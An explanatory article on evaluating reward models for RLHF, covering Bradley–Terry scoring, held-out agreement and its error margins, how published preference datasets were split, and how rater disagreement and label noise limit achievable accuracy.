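# What held-out agreement on preference data does and does not tell us about reward models

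## What is held-out agreement, and what does it measure?

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Companies use these scores to train language models, because people could not grade every answer produced during training. The reward model itself is trained on human comparisons. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developer trains the reward model to give that answer the higher score. To test the result, the developer sets aside some comparisons before training and measures the share in which the reward model scores the rater's choice higher. This share is called held-out agreement, or accuracy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the widely adopted way to judge a reward model.

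Much of this work follows the pattern of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe its three training steps in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. First, contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked four to nine sampled answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on every pair of answers in each ranking. Finally, the language model (called the policy) wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

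### From a comparison to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. The standard link between that number and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking sports teams by the results of their matches. It treats the two answers as opponents and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between their scores:

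P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change any predicted chance, so a score of 3.1 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a shirt, and the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula puts the probability that a rater prefers A at 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 0.69. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picked A, the penalty is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the rater picked B, it is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. The training algorithm adjusts the reward model's weights to minimise the average penalty over all pairs, which makes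 the observed labels as likely as possible. The pairs that affect the weights most are those where the model scored the rejected answer much higher than the chosen one. Pairs where it scored the chosen answer much higher have little effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, identifies this procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

On one interpretation, the 0.69 means that 69% of raters drawn at random from the population would pick A. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out this interpretation, which most earlier work left implicit. It assumes that each answer has a fixed true value, that each rater adds a personal bias to it, and that the differences between those biases follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. The randomness then comes from which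 rater receives the pair.

Sun and colleagues also point out that this use of the formula is very different from ranking chatbots, where 130 models share more than 1.7 million comparisons and each model appears in over 26,000 on average. An answer in a preference dataset typically appears in only one. Nobody could estimate its score from a single result, so the reward model has to infer scores from features of the text that many answers share, and a held-out test checks that inference.

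The assumptions may also fail. Raters' preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and no set of scores can reproduce such a pattern. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that the target of training in such cases is the Bradley–Terry model that best fits the preference probabilities in the data, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared. Their guarantee covers only the pairs compared in the data.

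### Two ways to use the scores

The simpler use is best-of-n selection. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change.

RLHF changes the weights. It searches for a policy that maximises

average score − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over answers sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each answer. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the starting policy wrote some answer with probability 0.05 and the new policy writes it with probability 0.50, the ratio is 10 and its logarithm is 2.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty lowers that answer's score by 0.23 points. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation,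 the stage at which raising the score further no longer improves the answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats best-of-n and reinforcement learning as the two typical ways of optimising against a reward model.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used for this step. It samples answers from the current policy and makes the ones that score better than expected more probable, while limiting how much the policy changes in each update. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer against that of the rejected one, with both measured relative to the starting policy.

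### An average over raters, prompts and pairs

Held-out agreement is the fraction of test pairs on which the reward model scores the rater's pick higher. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that covers 24 reward-model configurations, still computes pairwise accuracy this way.

The question is what the mean runs over. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a formal version. For one prompt, accuracy is the probability that the reward model and the true reward put two answers in the same order, with the pair drawn from some stated distribution; for a set of prompts, it is the mean of those probabilities. That already makes two distributions, one of prompts and one of answer pairs. No test set contains the true reward, though. It contains a label from a particular rater, and a different rater might have given a different label, so a third distribution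 enters:

held-out agreement = average, over raters, prompts and answer pairs, of [1 if the reward model orders the pair as the rater did, otherwise 0]

For InstructGPT, the raters were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI had selected with a screening test. The prompts came mostly from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models. Over 96% of the dataset was English, and open-ended writing tasks made up 45.6% of the customers' prompts, compared with 3.5% for classification. Most of the answers came from versions of the model that had gone through only the first training step, and a smaller number came from versions trained with PPO. An agreement figure on data like this is an average over that particular mix of raters, prompts and answers.

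Changing the mix of tasks in the test set can change held-out agreement even if the reward model stays the same. Suppose a reward model agrees with raters on 72% of chat pairs and 60% of coding pairs. Its overall agreement is 69.6% on a test set with 80% chat and 20% coding pairs, but 62.4% on one with 20% chat and 80% coding pairs.

Developers usually create the test set by shuffling all the comparisons and setting aside, say, a tenth. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) suggests treating the items in any such test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. Every comparison had the same chance of landing in the test set, so test pairs and training pairs follow the same distribution. If the developer fixed the reward model without looking at the test labels, its agreement rate on the test set is an unbiased estimate of its agreement rate in the population, though the two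 may differ by chance.

That argument holds only for further comparisons by the same raters, on prompts from the same sources, between answers from the same models. Agreement with other raters, on other prompts, or on answers from a newer policy is a different quantity. A larger test set from the old mixture gives a more precise estimate only of agreement on that mixture. Razin and colleagues note that during RLHF the reward model scores only the prompts in the training run and answers from the current policy, and that benchmark accuracy can mislead where these differ from the benchmark's contents. The answers will almost certainly differ somewhat, because RLHF is meant to change what the policy writes.

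### How precise the percentage is

Suppose the reward model agrees with the raters on 700 of 1,000 test pairs. Miller gives the standard error for scores of 0 and 1 as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which here is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000, or 1.45 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the result is 70% plus or minus 2.8 points. With 100 pairs, the margin is 9 points. Halving the margin from 2.8 to 1.4 points takes 4,000 pairs. These margins assume that the pairs are independent. Pairs that share a prompt or a rater often aren't, which makes the true margin wider.

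Margins of this size matter in published rankings. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, test whether reward models can recognise answers that obey a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter u, and they have 160 prompts for it. Near 50%, the margin on 160 items is 7.7 points. Four of the leading models in their results lie between 46.3% and 50.6% on this part, and the percentages alone cannot put those four in order. (The percentages are also on a different scale from pairwise agreement. The benchmark has the reward model find the one correct answer among four, so guessing earns 25% and not 50%.)

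A comparison between two reward models is much more precise if both score the same pairs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the analogy of an exam. If one student got 50% this year and another got 60% last year, last year's questions may have been easier, but that can't explain the gap if both took the same exam. Suppose reward model A agrees with the raters on 70% of one set of 1,000 pairs, and model B on 73% of a different set of 1,000. The margin of error on the difference is 4.0 points, so the 3-point gap could well be luck. Now suppose both score the same 1,000 pairs, and both are right on 650, both wrong on 220, only A right on 50 and only B right on 80. The totals are still 70% and 73%, but the 870 pairs on which the models do equally well no longer add noise, and the margin of error falls to 2.2 points. B is better on this population, by somewhere between 0.8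 and 5.2 points.

The gain from pairing depends on the two models tending to get the same pairs wrong. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) states this condition as a positive correlation between their results, and Miller expects it to hold even for unrelated models. For a coding test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that pairing lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and that averaging over repeated answers can lower it to between 2 and 4. An ordinary reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so only pairing helps there. It requires only keeping the result for each pair as well as the total.

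### What a good score establishes

Guessing gives 50% agreement. On 1,000 independent pairs, 70% is more than twelve standard errors above that, so chance can't explain it. Memorization can't either, provided the test pairs are really new to the reward model. The model has learned something about how this pool of raters chooses that carries over to comparisons outside the training data, but the percentage doesn't show what it learned. Where raters lean towards longer answers, for example, the rule "pick the longer one" would also beat 50%.

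Held-out agreement is also an easy and effective way to catch gross failures of training. If someone swaps the chosen and rejected columns in the training data, a reward model that would have reached 70% lands near 30%. If a bug cuts off the answers before they reach the reward model, agreement drops to about 50%. Ouyang and colleagues ran into a subtler problem. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and when the team shuffled all such pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass because each answer appeared in several pairs. When they instead processed all pairs from one prompt together, accuracy on the validation data improved a great deal.

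### What the average discards

Each pair counts as 1 or 0 in the mean, regardless of the size of the score difference. A reward model that scores the rater's choice 0.01 higher than the other answer counts the same as one that scores it 10 higher. Similarly, a reward model that gave the rater's choice a probability of 49% and one that gave it 1% are both counted as wrong, though the training penalty would be 0.71 for the first and 4.6 for the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking calibration (whether choices given a 70% probability occur about 70% of the time) and downstream behaviour alongside accuracy.

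Held-out agreement ignores how far apart a reward model's scores are, and whether that matters depends on how the model is used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to get the order right. That is true for best-of-n, which picks the top-scoring answer regardless of spacing. RLHF, however, subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, from the score. Dividing every score by 100 without changing β makes the penalty count 100 times as much relative to the score but leaves held-out agreement unchanged. Developers commonly normalise the scores, which corrects a uniform change of scale but not uneven spacing between answers. Razin and colleagues identify such spacing as one reason an accurate reward model can train a policy badly. Part of Malik and colleagues' benchmark tests spacing as well as order, using questions with several correct answers, such as "red" or "green" for a colour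 of the rainbow. A reward model does well on this part if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and keeps the correct answers' scores closer to each other than to the wrong ones.

Held-out agreement also doesn't measure how serious each error is. A pair in which one answer recommends a dangerous dose of a drug counts as much as a pair in which one answer is slightly wordier. Two reward models can both reach 70% even if one makes its 300 errors on near-ties and the other makes many of them on dangerous answers. The labels often lack the information needed to detect this difference. Some raters record how strongly they prefer an answer, but Lambert reports that the most common practice is to reduce such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Meta used the strength of preference in Llama 2's training formula but removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements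 at larger scale.

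## What have published reports actually held out?

To interpret a held-out percentage, readers need to know which raters, prompts and answer sources the test set shared with the training set. Published reports usually give only part of that information. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes OpenAI models trained to summarise Reddit posts, and Ouyang and colleagues later applied the method to general instructions with InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic chat assistant, and *Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's open chat models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a public preference dataset from NVIDIA and results for reward models trained on it.

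| Report | Unit of the split | Did test raters also label training data? | Source of prompts | Source of answers | Accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit post | Not stated | Reddit users | Reddit users, supervised models, best-of-n, PPO policies | 70.8% and 69.7% on answers from two supervised models; 62.3% on answers from a PPO policy |
| Ouyang and colleagues | User who wrote the prompt | Not stated for the main split | OpenAI customers (80%), raters (20%) | Mostly supervised models, some PPO policies | 72.4% for raters seen in training, 69.6% for new raters (separate experiment) |
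| Bai and colleagues | Not stated (95% training, 5% test) | Not stated | Raters | Anthropic models, with and without best-of-n | About 72% (helpfulness) |
| *Llama 2* | Example, with 1,000 held out per batch | Not stated | Raters | Two model variants per prompt | 63.2% (helpfulness), 64.5% (safety) |
| Wang and colleagues | Not stated in the main text | Not stated in the main text | Chatbot users (ShareGPT, WildChat-1M) | 17 models from several developers | No held-out figure in the main text |

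### Posts, conversations and weekly batches

Stiennon and colleagues split their data by post, so every summary of a given post fell on the same side of the split. After removing nearly 20,000 exact duplicates from the raw data, they held out about 5% of their 123,169 posts. The reward model was therefore tested on new posts, but these came from the same few forums as the training posts, and about two-thirds of the posts concerned relationships.

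Bai and colleagues don't say whether they made their 95/5 split by comparison or by conversation, and the choice greatly affects how much the training and test data overlap. A conversation typically contains about four comparisons. At each turn the rater picks one of two replies, and the conversation continues from the chosen one. If the team randomly split individual comparisons, then for a test comparison with three others from the same conversation, there was a 99.99% chance (1 − 0.05³) that at least one of those three was in the training set. Any that came from a later turn would also include the winning reply in its prompt. Splitting by conversation would have avoided this overlap.

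*Llama 2* reports that Meta collected preferences in weekly batches and held out 1,000 examples from each. Meta gathered new comparisons with the latest chat models before each round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on answers unlike those it has seen. This kept the test set up to date, but the published figures pool all the batches, and the final helpfulness reward model had trained on the rest of the same batches. The figures therefore don't measure how well a reward model trained up to one week would judge the next week's chat model, which was Meta's concern.

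### InstructGPT's split by customer

Ouyang and colleagues took more care over prompts than the other teams in the table. They kept all of each OpenAI customer's prompts in the same split (training, validation or test), accepted at most 200 prompts per user ID, and removed prompts that shared a long opening passage with another prompt.

Splitting by customer helps because one customer's prompts tend to resemble each other. Someone building a tool that summarises news might submit a hundred prompts, each an article followed by the same short instruction. A random split would put most of these in the training set and the rest in the test set. The check for shared openings would miss them, because each prompt opens with a different article. Splitting by customer keeps all hundred in the same set. Ouyang and colleagues say they wanted the validation set to contain different use cases from the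 training set.

However, their paper's main text refers to splitting by user ID, while the appendix refers to organisation ID. Two employees of one company may well submit the same template from separate accounts, and only a split by organisation would keep those prompts on the same side.

The cap of 200 prompts per customer limits how much any one customer can affect the result. The reward model's validation set had 14,399 customer prompts, so no customer could supply more than 1.4% of them. But customers in the validation set contributed 28 prompts each on average, against 5 in the training set, so there were roughly 500 customers in validation and 5,000 in training. This clustering makes the validation set less informative than its size suggests. With m prompts from each customer, the margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between results on two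 prompts from the same customer. If ρ were 0.05, 28 prompts per customer would widen the margin by about half.

The raters wrote about a fifth of the validation prompts, to get the project started, but the paper describes the split only for customers. Some of the raters' prompts were an instruction with several worked examples. The team turned each instruction with K examples into K training items, each using the other K − 1 examples as context. These items share nearly all their text, so it matters whether they all stayed on the same side of the split, and the paper doesn't make that clear.

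Splitting by customer also does nothing to separate raters. The customer who wrote a prompt didn't judge the answers; one of OpenAI's contractors did, and the same contractor could label prompts from training customers in the morning and validation customers in the afternoon. A good result on this split is evidence that the reward model handles new customers' requests as these contractors would. (The accuracies in the table come from a separate experiment in which the team did keep groups of raters apart.)

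### Whose answers the reward model saw

Stiennon and colleagues built their dataset over several rounds of training and list the source of each summary. By their counts, about 44% of the roughly 64,700 comparisons behind the final reward model included a summary written by the original Reddit poster, and about 23% included at least one from a policy trained with PPO. They reported agreement separately for different summary sources, and also for news articles, which the reward model had never trained on. Agreement was lower on the PPO policy's summaries, which a single pooled percentage would have hidden.

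Bai and colleagues ran most of their experiments on their "static" dataset. Its answers came from a language model that had not yet gone through RLHF, and some were chosen by best-of-n selection, usually with n = 16. They later collected 22,000 more comparisons from RLHF-trained models for other experiments. A test set drawn from the static data therefore contains almost none of the answers that a policy would write after training on the reward model's scores.

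The gap is wider still in the NVIDIA work. Wang and colleagues gathered answers from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, including versions of Gemma, Mistral and Phi 3. They then used the reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was not among the 17. Makers of public datasets can hardly avoid this gap, since they can't know which policies other people will train. A random held-out sample of this dataset would measure agreement on answers from those 17 models. A developer with another policy would need to label some of that policy's answers to measure agreement on them.

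### Why the accuracies can't be ranked

Anthropic's reward model scored higher in the table than Meta's (about 72% against 63.2%), but on a different test set, so it was not necessarily the better model. *Llama 2* reports that Meta's helpfulness reward model scored 63.2% on Meta's test set, 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80.0% on a Stanford dataset from online forums. Meta had mixed public preference data into its training set, which may have helped, but a 17-point gap for one reward model shows how much the score depends on the test. GPT-4, asked to choose between the two answers, scored only 58.6% on Meta's set.

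Reported agreement rates differ partly because papers treat near-ties differently, and near-ties are harder to predict. Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison in which the rater gave the weakest available preference. Meta kept the pairs that raters had marked "negligibly better" or unsure. Agreement will tend to be higher on a test set that leaves out near-ties, even if the reward models are equally good.

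Stiennon and colleagues also made their reported test harder by drawing both summaries in each pair from the same model at the same sampling temperature. The reward model therefore could not gain accuracy by recognising that one model writes better than another. Most of its training pairs, however, compared summaries from different sources.

The team tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random seeds, and kept the reward model that did best on a development set. Picking the best of many candidates favours those that got lucky on that set, so the chosen model's score there is likely to be too high. The team therefore left the 1,913 posts used for model selection out of the paper's evaluations. The development labels were also unusually clean, because the team kept only those given with enough confidence that researchers would be expected to agree with them 80% of the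 time. Anyone comparing validation accuracies across papers would need to know about both steps, which can't be inferred from the percentage alone.

### Benchmarks in place of held-out agreement

The main text of *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports no held-out agreement figure. Wang and colleagues evidently split their data, since they took the prompts for RLHF from each reward model's training set, but the main text doesn't describe how. It instead reports scores on two public benchmarks, 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, each from a different reward model.

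This is a reasonable choice for a public release, because everyone can run the same benchmark, whereas agreement with NVIDIA's raters means little to outside developers. But held-out agreement would have helped explain one of the results. A reward model trained only on the coding comparisons did poorly on the coding parts of both benchmarks, scoring 65.5% on one and 54.8% on the other. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks reward only correct code, while their raters were told to consider comments and style too. That is plausible, but the reward model may instead have learned little from the coding data. High agreement on held-out coding pairs would support the first explanation, and low agreement would support the second.

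When preference datasets are merged, a pair that one team held out for testing can end up in another team's training data. Wang and colleagues note that Skywork-Preference, another public collection, combines several existing datasets, including the predecessor of their own. To avoid overlap with that predecessor, they drew their general and science prompts from a different collection of chatbot conversations.

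### Raters are the distribution that teams rarely vary

The reports in the table separate training from test most carefully by prompt. Two teams split their data by post or by customer, so the test prompts were meaningfully new, though they came from the same sources. Answers usually come from the same models in training and test, except in the breakdown by Stiennon and colleagues. Raters get the least attention. No report in the table describes a main split with different raters in training and test, and only Ouyang and colleagues report a separate experiment that had one.

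This would matter less if the pools were large and varied. When Bai and colleagues vetted their crowdworkers, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, or 4% each on average. The static dataset has about 140,000 comparisons. Under a random 95/5 split, someone who supplied 4% of them would have about 5,300 in the training set and 280 in the test set, which is enough for a reward model to learn that person's habits and score better on the test set as a result. These raters also wrote their own prompts, as Meta's did, so a rater's favourite topics would appear in both sets along with the rater's taste. Splitting by rater would change the overlap in both topics and taste.

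Selection narrows the pool of raters further. Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors partly for agreeing with the researchers' own rankings, with a soft cutoff at 75%. Stiennon and colleagues dismissed their lowest-performing raters and kept good ones for the life of the project. To watch for gradual changes in taste, they included the same type of comparison in most batches and checked that the raters' preference stayed roughly constant. This check measures change within one pool over time, so it can't show whether a different pool would have the same preferences.

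The NVIDIA dataset has a far larger pool, with over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, and hints that rater pools differ. Raters from the vendor Scale AI mostly expressed clear preferences on general, science and coding tasks, while those from another vendor, Translated, gave mostly hedged judgements on multilingual tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced closer answers. The data can't separate these explanations because the two vendors worked on different tasks.

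Even with 6,400 raters, it is hard to create a rater-disjoint split after labelling. Each final label in this dataset averages the three most similar judgements out of three to five. Suppose a developer reserved a random 5% of raters for testing, and all raters judged equal numbers of randomly assigned samples. All three averaged judgements would come from reserved raters in about one sample in 8,000, which leaves around 5 test samples out of 40,476. To get a usable test set, the developer would have to reserve raters before labelling starts and give them their own samples.

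## How high can agreement go when raters disagree?

Two people who read the same pair of answers often choose differently, and this limits how often any reward model can agree with the labels. A test pair usually has one rater's label. Suppose 80% of the rater pool would pick answer A and 20% would pick B. A reward model that scores A higher will match the label 80% of the time, and a model that sees only the text can't do better. The accuracy ceiling is the average of these best possible match rates over all the test pairs.

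### From inter-rater agreement to the ceiling

Developers rarely know how the whole pool would vote on each pair, but some have measured how often two raters agree, and that narrows the ceiling to a range. Let m be the share of the pool that sides with the majority on a given pair. Two independent raters agree when both side with the majority, which has probability m², or both with the minority, which has probability (1 − m)²:

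agreement on the pair = m² + (1 − m)² = 2m² − 2m + 1

The best reward model always gives the majority's choice the higher score, so it matches a random rater with probability m, the share of raters in the majority. When m is 80%, the model matches a random rater 80% of the time, but a second rater does so only 68% of the time because the second rater is sometimes in the minority.

Real datasets mix clear pairs with close ones, and the ceiling depends on the mix. Take an average agreement of 73%. Perhaps every pair splits the pool 84 to 16, in which case the ceiling is 84%. Or perhaps the pool is unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. Raters then agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which again makes 73%, but the best model also scores only 73%, since nothing can predict a coin toss. Every other mix falls between these two. With A as the average agreement:

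A ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

Solving the first formula for m gives the upper limit. The limit also holds for averages because the square-root curve bends downwards, so mixing clear and close pairs can only lower the average m. If raters agree 63% of the time, the ceiling is between 63% and 75.5%.

The inequality above shows that inter-rater agreement is the lowest value the ceiling can take, but people often treat it as the most a model can reach. For example, the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), a study of tweets in 13 languages, is that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) cites simulations by Richie, Grover and Tsui titled "Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance".

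*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. The reward model that Bai and colleagues trained for Anthropic's early assistant did better, reaching about 72% on held-out helpfulness comparisons, though this is still below 75.5%. Some of the gap between 63% and 72% may come from easier test pairs, because Bai's team had discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences.

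The derivation also assumes that the model can't tell who labelled a pair. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes a case where that assumption fails. Experts reading brain recordings usually agree with each other 82% to 88% of the time, but this did not limit models tested on a dataset that a single team had labelled, because a model can learn one team's judgement. Such a model is limited instead by how consistently that team labels. A reward model could gain in the same way if the wording of a prompt revealed who labelled the pair.

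### Measured agreement

Most published agreement rates fall between 55% and 80%. The lowest one here comes from *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). Wu asked 50 people recruited online to judge pairs from HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's preference data, and compared their choices with the original labels.

| Source | Whose choices | Agreement | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two raters, Reddit summaries | 72% | 72–83% |
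| Stiennon and colleagues | Two raters, news summaries | 66.9% | 67–79% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two raters who labelled training data | 72.6% | 73–84% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two raters who did not | 77.3% | 77–87% |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues, on Anthropic's data | A researcher and a crowdworker | about 63% | 63–75.5% |
| Wu | A new participant and the original rater | 56.1% | 56–67% |

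The last two rows compare people from different pools, so their ceilings are only rough.

Stiennon and colleagues note that, on news articles, their larger reward model agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as raters agreed with each other (66.9%). But the limit on the model's agreement with raters could have been as high as 79%.

Another of their measurements helps to locate the ceiling within its range. Replacing one rater's label with the most common label from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If all the disagreement had come from pairs that split the raters evenly, voting would have gained nothing. If every pair had split the pool 83 to 17, the vote of three would have matched the majority 92% of the time and agreed with a researcher 78% of the time. The observed gain is close to the gain in the second case, and it implies a ceiling of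 roughly 80% to 83% if the researchers are treated as members of the same pool. However, the paper gives no margin of error for the gain, and a true gain of 3 points would allow a ceiling as low as 76%.

Agreement rates depend on the pairs being compared as much as on the raters. In the same project, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons (two summaries from one PPO policy) to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. Sun and colleagues model this by assuming that a rater is more likely to pick the better answer when the two differ more in quality. In their example, a tenfold increase in the variance of quality among a model's answers raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 84%, with no change in the raters. A difference in the pairs may also explain why the held-out raters in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed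 with each other more often than the training raters did, even though the held-out raters had not taken the screening test. If the two groups judged different outputs, the rates don't show which group was more careful.

### Strong and weak preferences

Meta's raters recorded how much better they found the chosen answer, and *Llama 2* reports accuracy at each level. Its helpfulness reward model agreed with the raters on 80.7% of pairs marked "significantly better", 67.5% of those marked "better", 60.9% of "slightly better" and 54.7% of "negligibly better" or unsure. With only one label per pair, we can't tell whether the 54.7% means the reward model was poor at subtle distinctions or whether a second rater would have done no better.

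Wang, Zheng and colleagues estimated preference strength without asking raters. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order, and averaged the ten score differences (chosen minus rejected) for every pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, even though the models had been trained to score the chosen answer higher. The team then sorted the validation pairs by this average and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 matched the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54.4% of those with averages near zero, and 16.4% of those with the most negative averages.

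At both extremes, GPT-4 agreed with the reward models. The team concluded that many labels at the low extreme were wrong, and reversing the labels of the lowest 20% of training pairs improved validation accuracy. But GPT-4 and the reward models could share a bias that the original raters lacked, so this evidence can't prove that the raters were mistaken.

Predicting the strength of a preference is harder than predicting its direction. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to predict labels on a seven-level scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset, the model predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time.

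### Correcting the score for label errors

If minority choices count as errors, a developer can estimate how often the reward model sides with the majority. Let e be the share of test labels that go against the majority, and t the share of pairs on which the model sides with it. The model matches a label either when both follow the majority or when both go against it:

measured agreement = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e

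Solving for t gives

t = (measured − e) / (1 − 2e)

A measured 70% with an error rate e of 16% becomes (0.70 − 0.16) / 0.68, or about 79%. The result is sensitive to e. The same 70% becomes 75% if e is 10%, and 90% if e is 25%. The correction also divides the margin of error by 1 − 2e, so the 2.8 points for 1,000 pairs become 4.1 when e is 16%.

Some training methods use the same denominator. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that subtracts the expected effect of reversed labels from the training loss and divides the result by 1 − 2e. When the error rate e is 50%, the denominator is zero and the labels provide nothing to learn from. The guide puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%. Rater agreement of 63% would imply an error rate of 24.5% if errors were spread evenly over all pairs.

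The correction fails when the error rate differs between pairs, as it almost always does. Suppose half the pairs split the rater pool 95 to 5 and the other half 60 to 40, and the model sides with the majority on 90% of the first half and 60% of the second. Its measured agreement is 69% and the average error rate is 22.5%, so the formula returns 84.5%, but its true accuracy against the majority is 75%. The formula overestimates accuracy because it in effect gives clear pairs more weight than close ones, and the model does better on clear pairs. The example is realistic, since two raters would agree on 71% of these pairs.

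The formula also fails if the model has learned the raters' errors. A model that reproduced every label, including the wrong ones, would have 100% measured agreement, and with e at 16% the formula would return 124%. A developer could see that this result is impossible, but a smaller overlap in errors would inflate the estimate without any obvious sign of a problem.

Recent noise estimates have this problem. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues used Cleanlab, a tool for finding suspect labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the samples in HelpSteer, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, which is based on Reddit votes. If 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF were independent errors, no reward model could agree with more than 61% of them, yet Anthropic's reached about 72% on its helpfulness data. The flagged share is probably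 higher than the error rate because Pan and colleagues work with single answers instead of pairs, so a decent answer that lost to a better one can look mislabelled. Their percentages may help to rank datasets, but they shouldn't be used as e in the formula.

### What happens when training labels are wrong

Errors in training labels usually lower a reward model's test accuracy only slightly. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in some of the training pairs from four public datasets, then trained four language models as reward models on each dataset. With 30% of the pairs swapped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90% of their best test accuracy. The lowest, Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, kept 78.9%, and the highest kept 95.4%. At those rates, a model whose best accuracy was 70% would fall to between 55% and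 67%.

Randomly swapping labels does little harm because it rarely changes which answer has the majority. If 84% of raters prefer A and 30% of labels are swapped, A's share falls to 0.84 × 0.7 + 0.16 × 0.3, or 63.6%, and A still wins. The reward model should still score A higher, but the score difference that fits the labels shrinks from 1.66 to 0.56. Shen and colleagues observed this effect, with predicted probabilities clustering around 50% as they swapped more labels.

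When 30% of labels are swapped, each label for a fairly close pair also carries only about (1 − 2 × 0.3)², or 16%, as much information as a clean one, so the noise acts somewhat like throwing away five-sixths of the data. This lowers accuracy only a little where data is plentiful. Depending on the model, training on 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach more than 95% of the accuracy achieved with the full dataset, though SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, needed at least half.

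Wu found a similar pattern on HH-RLHF with two smaller models. Swapping 10% of the training labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, and the smaller model stayed above 61% with 30% swapped. The average score difference fell much faster, halving when 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. A smaller score difference isn't necessarily a flaw, since a reward model trained on less reliable labels should be less confident. But a developer who looked only at accuracy would be unlikely to notice the swaps, because it takes about 10,000 test pairs to bring the margin of error down to 0.9 points.

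The effect of label errors depends more on which labels are wrong than on how many. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score differences, the reward signal stayed largely intact. Reversing the 30% with the smallest differences nearly destroyed it. Random errors partly cancel out, but reversing every close pair teaches the model the opposite rule for close pairs. People's errors are probably also concentrated on close pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses this idea in a training method that lets the chance of a label error depend on the content of each pair.

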